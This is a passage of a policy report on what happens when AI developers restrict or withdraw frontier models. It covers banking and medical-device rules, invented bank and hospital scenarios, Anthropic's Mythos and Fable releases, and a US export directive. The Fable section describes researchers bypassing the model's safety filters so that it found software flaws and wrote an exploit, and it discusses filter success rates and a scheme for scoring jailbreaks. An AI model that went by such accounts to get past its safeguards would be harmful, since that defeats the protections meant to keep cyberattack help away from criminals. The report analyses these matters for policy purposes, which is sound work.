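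In December 2024 the FTC and the US Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, without replacing them at the time, and told companies to consult the statutes and case law. A group of developers can still describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover technical standards and agreements with environmental or social aims, but they were not written for a pause in research.

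Anthropic appears to take the legal risk seriously, and its account of the summer incidents called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Companies may jointly ask a government to impose one. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that companies do not violate antitrust law by petitioning for legislation, even when they would benefit from it. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used the act in 2020 for medical supplies, but it is meant to secure production and would be an odd basis for holding products back. A statute that required every developer to pause on the same finding would be simpler, because companies would be obeying the law and would not need their rivals'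 consent.

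## Banks and hospitals that depend on the model

Before a bank or hospital relies on an AI model for important work, it usually has to confirm that the system works, and sometimes has to convince a regulator too. It tests one version of the model with its own data, instructions and staff. If the developer later finds that this version has met a trigger and restricts it, those tests no longer apply to the system in use. The restriction may make the public safer, but it leaves the bank or hospital either without a tool it needs or with one that nobody has checked.

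Software at a bank or hospital can fail even if the model it depends on stays available. Suppose a developer adds a filter against questions about biological weapons. A doctor's notes on suspected anthrax or botulism might trigger it, so the software could fail for a few patients with rare and urgent illnesses, even though the version number had not changed. The developer might instead move customers to an older, less capable version, or restrict access to customers who pass new identity checks. A hospital could pass the checks, but that might take longer than a weekend.

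Customers can also lose a model for reasons outside the developer's control, as they did in June 2026 when American export controls effectively took two Anthropic models off the market.

### What replaced SR 11-7

From 2011, large American banks tested their models under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On April 17, 2026, those two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. SR 26-2 describes validation as checking that a model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. The same principles apply to a model bought from a supplier, even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret.

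Under the guidance, a bank normally validates a model before using it. If it has an urgent business need, it can use the model before validating it, as long as it considers the model's limitations, tells the people affected, and restricts or closely watches its use. That exception would suit a bank whose AI supplier had just withdrawn a model. But a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a formula that scores loan applications but not a general-purpose model that summarises the applications.

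The guidance is also weaker than a rule. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that generative AI is still subject to the general risk-management expectations for banks. So an American bank that switches overnight to an untested general-purpose model does not breach SR 26-2, but the agencies can act if poor control of the model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

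A commentary in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), objects that bankers must now work out the rest for themselves. In the bulletin accompanying the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

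On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order substituted for artificial intelligence. Controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow (OCC, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a use after a material change, adapt its testing to models that a supplier continuously updates, and test its plans for suspending a system and falling back on another process. All of these steps are optional. An examiner can ask to see a fallback plan, but a bank without one has not violated the framework.

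By June, bank examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). But the OCC and the FDIC have told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). An untested fallback may not look like a material financial risk until the bank needs it.

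Separate guidance from 2023 covers banks' suppliers and stands until the agencies finish a replacement they proposed in September. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives December 16 as the new deadline for comments. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says banks would concentrate on "higher-risk" suppliers, whose disruption either could cause a significant breach of law or is reasonably likely to occur and could materially harm the bank's finances. For an AI model, the likelihood of disruption depends partly on how close the model is to a trigger, which the developer knows and the bank usually does not. The bank would remain liable for regulated work its supplier does.

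### Oversight of suppliers in the EU and the UK

The EU's financial resilience law, DORA, covers sudden withdrawals in more detail. If a technology service supports a "critical or important" function, the bank's contract must set notice periods and require the supplier to report anything that might materially affect the service. The contract must also give the bank the right to inspect the supplier and require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. The bank must document and test an exit plan. A term that let the developer cut off such a service in two days for safety reasons would be hard to reconcile with the transition period.

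DORA also lets European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 firms, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that first list. Many banks buy their models through a cloud service, so the authorities can inspect the cloud provider but have no similar power over the developer, which decides whether its model has met a trigger.

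The UK has a comparable regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury chooses which suppliers it covers after consulting them and the financial regulators (HM Treasury, 2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA have overseen them jointly since July 13.

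The four designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* likens to the high-level principles for financial firms. More detailed requirements cover how a supplier manages changes and how it would end a service. If the Treasury designated an AI developer, regulators could ask long before a trigger was met how the developer would restrict a model without disabling several banks at once.

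The UK may designate AI providers as critical third parties. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes a rolling programme with more designations to come. The first four providers designated were all cloud providers. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Banks keep all their existing duties on outsourcing and resilience under the new regime, as Thomas stresses in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. They must, for example, set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest disruption the bank judges tolerable, and stay within it.

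The United States is moving a little in this direction. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports a plan for more supervision of the companies that run banks' main account systems, because some of them tell banks too little. The Bank Service Company Act already lets federal regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. Neither the plan nor the act was designed for the developer of a general model.

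### A bank loses its model in 48 hours

In this invented example, an American national bank and its subsidiaries in Frankfurt and London use version 4 of a general model, bought through a cloud company, to sort alerts about possible money laundering. About 4,000 alerts arrive each working day. The model closes 3,200 of them as harmless, and 40 analysts review the other 800, 20 each.

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer announces that version 4 has met its trigger for cyberattacks. From 9 a.m. on Wednesday, only approved security firms will be able to use it. Version 3 will stay available to everyone.

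With overtime, the analysts could review perhaps 1,000 alerts a day. Without any model, the backlog would grow by 3,000 alerts a day and reach 30,000 after ten working days. Version 3 could prevent this by safely closing 3,000 alerts a day and leaving the rest to the analysts, even if it did not match version 4.

| What the bank must do | Whom it must ask or tell | Which duties collide |
|---|---|---|
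| Choose between version 3, another supplier and manual review, and test the choice on old alerts | Its own validators and executives; no American regulator has to approve the model | The need to act by Wednesday, and the need to test first |
| Keep reporting suspicious activity: in the US within 30 days of detecting it, or 60 if there is no suspect; in Germany without delay | The authorities that receive the reports | The developer's safety commitment, and the bank's duty to detect financial crime |
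| In Frankfurt, start the exit plan if the function is critical or important | The cloud company, and through it the developer; the supervisor, if the disruption is a major incident | The 48-hour restriction, and the transition period in the contract |
| In London, keep any important service that depends on the alerts within its impact tolerance | The PRA and the FCA, if the bank expects to exceed it | The developer's timetable, and the bank's tolerance |
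| Before moving a critical function to a new supplier, investigate the supplier and agree the contract terms that DORA requires | The new supplier; the EU supervisor, which must hear about the planned contract | Proper checks, which take weeks, and a two-day deadline |

The American reporting period starts when the bank knows of suspicious activity or has reason to suspect it, so an unread alert may not start the period. But a bank with 30,000 unread alerts is probably not running the monitoring programme that the law requires.

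Two days may not be enough to show that version 3, the obvious choice, is safe. Suppose version 4 wrongly closes 1 alert in 1,000 and version 3 wrongly closes 3. The bank would go from missing about three suspicious cases a day to missing nine. If its staff checked 500 of version 3's closures on old alerts, they would have a 22 percent chance of finding no errors (0.997⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). If they checked 5,000, they would almost certainly see the problem. The staff can't carefully read 5,000 files by Wednesday, but the bank could have collected the files beforehand and recorded the correct decision for each.

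Most of the approval the bank needs is internal. It can run version 3 from Wednesday, have analysts recheck a sample of closed alerts each day, and explain the decision to its supervisors. The restriction would be expensive and some criminals might go undetected, but the bank has a lawful way to continue.

### Medical devices and planned changes

A hospital can often change its administrative tools as freely as the bank can. In the United States, software that drafts discharge letters is generally not a medical device, so the hospital can change the model behind it after its own checks. Software that analyses a scan is a device, and its maker needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

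Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new clearance if it later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide an ordinary application within 90 days of review time, and applications for some well-defined changes within 30 days. Replacing the AI model inside a device will often be a significant change, and even a 30-day review is far too slow if the model's developer acts in 48 hours.

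In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker lists the intended changes, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can introduce those changes without further approval, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. A typical change would be retraining the software on images from a new scanner.

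The plan was meant for improvements that the maker chooses. After a trigger, the maker might need to move to an older, weaker model because another company has withdrawn the current one. The FDA could reasonably accept a switch to one named version with a fixed test. Permission to use "any comparable model" would be much harder to justify, since nobody could assess the risks of a model that does not exist yet.

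In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis usually needs a certificate under the Medical Device Regulation from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. The maker generally needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. Since January 2025, the maker has also had to warn authorities and its customers at least six months before an expected interruption in supply that could seriously harm patients. The law allows shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, which ought to cover an interruption that an AI developer causes without warning. American law requires comparable notice only for certain devices needed in a public health emergency.

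The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is in a device that needs a notified body's assessment, so the maker will also have to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The maker and its AI supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. Changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which is similar to the American plan.

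Those duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028. It also moved the date for listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, though the invented bank's alert sorter would probably fall outside the credit category. Until August 2028, a European device maker is covered by the device rules but cannot use the AI Act to demand that written agreement. The model's developer already owes the device maker technical documentation, under a duty that has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but that documentation does not keep the model running.

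### A hospital loses its scan alerts

In a second invented case, the same developer makes the same Monday announcement. Hospitals in Ohio and Antwerp have bought software that runs on version 4. It reads head scans and patients' notes and moves suspected brain bleeds to the front of the radiologist's queue. A scan showing a bleed waits about 10 minutes for a radiologist with the software, compared with about 40 minutes at night without it.

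Each hospital first has to find out that the restriction affects it. The announcement comes from a company it has no contract with, and the product's label may not mention the model. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated lists of their suppliers. A hospital with such a list might not learn about the restriction until the alerts stopped on Wednesday.

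| Who | What it must do | Whom it must ask or tell | Which duties collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio hospital | Bring in more radiologists or read scans in order of arrival; warn emergency staff that the queue has changed; keep accepting patients | The device maker; its own medical and safety leads | The developer's restriction, and the duty to examine everyone who comes to its emergency department |
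| Device maker, in the US | Stop supplying the alerts, or move to version 3 if the change plan or a new clearance allows it | The FDA, unless its plan covers the switch | A quick repair for patients, and prior review of the device |
| Antwerp hospital | Make the same staffing changes and record any harm to patients | The device maker; the Belgian authority if a serious incident occurs | Continuity of care, and the ban on using an uncertified substitute |
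| Device maker, in the EU | Give what notice it can; have version 3 assessed, or seek an emergency exemption | The notified body; the Belgian authority | Six months' notice of an interruption, and a supplier that gave two days |

Both hospitals can go back to reading scans in the order they arrive, as they did before they bought the software. This is lawful, but patients with bleeds will wait half an hour longer. Version 3 would be a faster remedy, but the device maker may not be allowed to supply it. A hospital that connected version 3 to its scanner on its own might take on the legal duties of a manufacturer.

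Suppose the maker has a change plan that names version 3 as a fallback. To switch, the maker must show that version 3 finds at least 90 percent of bleeds, using the lower limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. On Monday afternoon it runs version 3 on 300 stored scans with known bleeds, and version 3 finds 276, or 92 percent. With so few scans, the lower limit is only 88 percent, so version 3 fails. With 1,000 scans and the same 92 percent, the lower limit would be just above 90 percent, and version 3 would pass. It would also have to avoid flagging too many healthy patients, because false alarms would delay the review of real bleeds.

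The model is equally good in both tests, which differ in how many scans the maker collected in advance. Running the model on 1,000 scans takes hours, but obtaining those scans, with an agreed diagnosis for each, can take many months.

### Notice, fallbacks and approval in advance

Longer notice would help both institutions, but the danger would last longer and criminals would learn when their access will end. A developer can reduce these risks by giving different customers different deadlines. In both invented cases, the danger is that strangers will use version 4 to plan cyberattacks. Software that accepts only head scans and returns a place in a queue would be of little use to a hacker, so the developer could cut off the public on Wednesday and keep supplying the model to that software for another month.

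The same exception would be a mistake for some other triggers. If the developer feared that spies were about to steal the model's weights, keeping the servers running for hospitals would leave the weights exposed to theft. If the developer had found that the model deceived its users, hospitals would need to stop using it before anyone else. A commitment could state in advance which triggers allow extra time for regulated users.

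A fallback model is more dependable than a promise of notice, provided that the bank or device maker keeps it tested. Either could run the fallback on a sample of real cases each week and compare its results with the main model's. A fallback from the same developer is the easiest to integrate, but one government order or one flaw could make both models unavailable. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when the bank needs it. If the two chances are independent, the chance that the bank has neither model is 1 percent. If the same events always affect both models, it is still 10 percent.

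A bank or hospital can partly protect itself by keeping an open-weight model on its own servers, where the developer cannot switch it off. Such models trailed the leaders by only four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests, and an older model may be good enough for many routine jobs. But the institution would have to secure and maintain the model itself, which would be hard for a small bank or a rural hospital.

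In *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it’s too late*, the veteran risk manager Jeannie Pumphrey calls contract terms and exit plans crucial safeguards. A useful contract would require the developer to:

- announce changes to the model, including changes to its filters;
- keep a named older version available for a fixed period;
- say whether a restriction results from a safety trigger, and whether it affects the fallback too;
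- provide enough test access for the customer to check a replacement.

The contract should not oblige a developer to keep supplying a model that the law, or the developer's own published framework, requires it to restrict. Without this exception, the developer would have to break either the contract or the requirement, and the risk of a customer claiming damages could discourage it from acting on the trigger.

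Few customers can obtain such terms alone. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) describes how small banks become dependent on suppliers when they lack the power to negotiate. The draft American guidance on suppliers would recognise consortiums in which banks manage supplier risks together. In such a consortium, fifty small banks could share a contract, a fallback and a set of test cases. Any mistake in the fallback would affect all of them, so each bank would still need to test it on its own customers' data.

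Regulators can save the most time by approving emergency changes before the emergency. The change plan is the best existing way to do this in health. The FDA could publish a short template for supplier withdrawals, with fields for the fallback's name, the minimum test, the monitoring after the switch and an expiry date. It already lets makers of some high-risk devices make certain safety improvements to labels and manufacturing while it reviews the changes. In the EU, a national authority can allow a device without the usual assessment when public health or patient safety requires it. The authority considers each request separately, so makers would benefit from drafting their applications in advance.

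Bank regulators need fewer new rules. They could extend SR 26-2's exception for urgent business needs to generative AI, with the same conditions. A bank would then know on Monday morning that a limited, closely monitored switch is acceptable. An expiry date matters because "urgent" exceptions tend to become permanent, and a bank that has run an unvalidated model for six months no longer has an emergency.

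### Regulate the model or its uses?

These remedies reflect a long-running dispute over whether to put the duties on the developer of the general model or have each sector's regulator govern how its own firms use the model.

The OCC gives a good example in favour of regulating uses. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents, yet a capability trigger would apply only to the sophisticated model. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools to keep banks' systems safe. Similarly, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly, which would leave more to device law.

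Existing tools help only if regulators use them. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the demands of state attorneys general with the conduct of federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. The OCC's November framework has since filled part of this gap but sets no requirements. The Treasury Committee called for AI providers to be designated because of a different concern. If many firms depend on one supplier, a regulator that checks each firm separately may never examine the weakness they share.

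The bank case shows a serious gap in a system that regulates only how models are used. Supervisors could require the bank to maintain and test a fallback, which would keep it running through Wednesday. But the trigger was about cyberattacks, and the attackers are not regulated users. Criminals could use version 4 against banks and hospitals even if every one of them had perfect controls, and only a duty on the developer can address that risk.

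A system that regulated only the model would fail the bank in a different way. Even if the developer in the example had fully followed its safety framework, the bank might still have had 30,000 unread alerts, because the developer has no reason to know that the bank exists or how many analysts it employs.

Sector regulation does better in the hospital case. The FDA has a device maker it can hold responsible, a test with a pass mark, and a way to approve the switch in advance. A central AI regulator would be badly placed to decide that a system must find 90 percent of brain bleeds. But neither the device maker nor the FDA can make the developer keep version 3 running or explain what changed in version 4, so even a very good change plan could end up naming a fallback that no longer exists.

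A common rule of thumb in law and economics assigns each duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. By that standard, the developer should test for dangerous capabilities, warn its customers of changes and keep an older version available where that is safe. The bank and the device maker should prepare the fallback, because only they know the task. The sector regulator should decide how well the fallback must perform. This division would cost developers far less than learning every customer's business.

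It is not obvious who should decide whether patients or the public bear the risk when no fallback is ready. At present the developer decides alone. The FDA knows what a 30-minute delay does to someone with a brain bleed, but it has not seen the evidence about the trigger. A workable default would be for the restriction to take effect on time unless the sector regulator requests a narrow extension and whoever verifies triggers confirms that the extension would not bring the danger back. The hospital could probably get an extension for the scan software until it finished testing version 3. The bank probably could not, because it can run version 3 and check a sample by hand.

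Developers would object that every regulated customer would apply for an extension, and that a regulator with no responsibility for the wider danger would support every application. That pressure would be lower if extensions had a short time limit, those granted were listed publicly, and customers could apply only if they had tested their fallback within the past year.

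## Infrastructure, dangerous biology and export control

In critical infrastructure, dangerous biology and export control, a public authority may already have either evidence about a model or power over its developer, while a banking or health regulator usually has neither. Grid regulators can impose binding security standards, biosecurity officials decide which laboratories may hold dangerous pathogens, and the US Commerce Department can forbid a company to supply foreigners. Two episodes involving Anthropic's models in 2026 tested some of these powers on short notice.

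### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

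Anthropic gave the model to defenders so they could fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2 it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

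The announcement cites no threshold from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It does say that before releasing models of this class widely, the company needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try these safeguards on a less capable model. This resembles a conditional commitment, but the announcement gives no test or pass mark. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, interpreted the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare.

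Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the alarm, since it would charge participants for the model once the credits ran out. The FCA and other British authorities, which had no such interest, took a similarly serious view of frontier models in general that May, but their statement did not assess Mythos.

### What regulators asked of their firms

WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, issued the notice *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) nine days after the announcement. It described the model as a change in the speed and scale of existing threats, with flaws now used in attacks within hours of their discovery.

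British financial authorities followed on May 15, when the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms in a joint statement that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, at lower cost. They said boards should understand the risk well enough to set strategy, and firms should be able to fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers. Firms should also plan for flaws in suppliers' products and open-source software, account for systems that vendors no longer support, and consider whether their insurance is adequate.

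The authorities said their statement was not meant to introduce new expectations, but Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing rules. A bank that ignored the statement would not have broken a new rule, but after a security breach it would struggle to argue that it had not been warned.

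On May 21, New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to the banks and insurers it regulates. According to Faegre Drinker's summary, the department warned that such models might soon be widely available and urged firms to improve their security before then. The department will receive frontier developers' incident reports from January 2027, so it could base future warnings on information the public lacks.

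Energy regulators have stronger powers, but public documents are less clear about what they asked of utilities regarding Mythos. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, a utility that breaks it can be fined more than $1 million per violation per day. FERC (2026) brought in new baseline controls for lower-risk grid systems in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

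NERC can move faster by issuing an alert. Its May 2026 alert, for example, concerned the electricity demand of data centres. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and later answer 33 questions about seven "Essential Actions". They faced no penalty for not carrying out the actions. NERC could use a similar alert about a model finding to learn within weeks which utilities were unprepared, though the alert could not force them to prepare.

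*Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, from IFP, a think tank that wants tougher rules, says that enforceable security standards for large data centres connected to the grid are years away on NERC's current course, while the added risk from AI is "likely mere months away".

Federal cyber agencies took on the job of sharing the software flaws that AI models found. President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for a clearinghouse in which government and industry would find and fix such flaws together. The administration announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. According to S&P Global, it uses models such as Mythos to send prioritised warnings and fixes to defenders in government and the private sector.

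### A deadline without a date

Anthropic's decision in effect put other industries on a deadline. The British statement came 38 days after the announcement, and the New York letter came after 44. Neither authority had set the trigger, and no utility or bank outside the programme could know how long it had.

The obvious end date would be the day Anthropic released a similar model to the public, which was June 9, only nine weeks after the announcement and 19 days after the New York letter. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic kept the distinction in later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and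 safeguards* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as still restricted in September. In October, the company introduced three tiers of access for security professionals.

If Fable's safeguards worked, the real deadline was the release of a comparable model without safeguards, most likely an open-weight one, because attackers would have to wait until then. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months, which would put that release between early August and early November 2026, but it warned against assuming that they would match the latest jumps in capability so quickly.

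The difference between four months and seven matters a great deal to a utility. Consider a hypothetical utility that has 600 newly discovered flaws to fix and can safely test and install 20 fixes a week. It would need 30 weeks, or about seven months, to finish. After four months, about 260 flaws would remain. A regulator that gave utilities a planning date, even an uncertain one, would help them decide whether to hire more staff or disconnect their oldest systems.

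Anthropic also decided who got early access. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, while most small banks had to wait for their software suppliers to issue fixes. Starting with the companies that make the most widely used software made sense, because one repair by Microsoft protects many customers. But a financial regulator might have added a little-known payments processor that many banks depend on. The June executive order moves partway towards shared selection by letting developers work with the government to choose trusted partners.

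### The export directive of June 12

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop supplying either model without a licence to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and did not detail the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

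Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how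 to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same demonstration.

On June 26, Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic says its commitments include giving the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

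### Whose safeguards had failed?

When it released Fable 5, Anthropic said that it was probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It had therefore set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor bypass would unlock only requests within this "safety margin". Anthropic considered Amazon's technique a minor bypass. The government's letter contained no rule for separating minor bypasses from serious ones, and if any bypass justifies removing a model, no current model could stay on sale.

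After the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more ordinary coding. An attacker who can keep trying may still get through. At exactly 99 percent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic responds that the few responses that slip through lack enough detail to help an attacker, and it monitors use to shut down successful attacks.

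CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says its researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see what finding justified the order. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. The evaluation behind the order is not public, so outsiders cannot compare it with CAISI's later view.

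Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. With a common scale, officials and Anthropic would at least have seen which of these points they disagreed about.

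The order was also a poor match for the danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, but export law deals with foreigners. The order stopped American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. It also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen to receive it, though some got it back two weeks later.

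### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce's regulations also let it privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security, Commerce has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China.

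According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce for the first time treated the model itself as the controlled technology and remote use of the model as an export. Its own bureau had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. The letter also used a rule about specific countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

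Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is released. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of such answers (distillation). The essay finds this reply weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though an expert may be able to reverse-engineer its source code.

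No court has decided the question. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual requirements for public notice and court review, so a future challenger would have fewer arguments than in an ordinary dispute with a regulator.

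The government can therefore still use this threat. When a congressman asked how it could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. On June 26, the day Commerce first eased the controls on Anthropic, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first.

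### Dangerous biology

If a developer's safeguards fail and a model gives advice about a biological weapon, existing law offers a second line of defence. It mostly controls materials, which a model cannot supply.

The main American control on dangerous pathogens and toxins is the Federal Select Agent Program, which is based on a 2002 law. The health and agriculture departments keep a list of agents. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, have its staff pass a federal security check, accept inspections and report any theft or loss. Possessing a listed agent without registration can be a crime. The departments must review the list at least every two years, but can change it sooner. In November 2021, the health department added certain laboratory-made coronaviruses through a rule that took effect immediately and invited comments afterwards.

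The health secretary could lawfully consider a finding about an AI model when deciding whether to list a biological agent. The secretary must weigh factors such as the agent's effect on people and the available treatments, and may add any other criterion the secretary considers appropriate, which could include evidence that AI had made the agent much easier to misuse. But the most worrying agents are mostly on the list already, and the registration rules do little about someone who never approaches a registered laboratory.

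Checks on orders for synthetic DNA are more relevant to such a person. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with sequences of concern and check who the customer is. Many do so voluntarily, but careful screening costs money that a careless competitor saves, and a customer refused by one company can try another.

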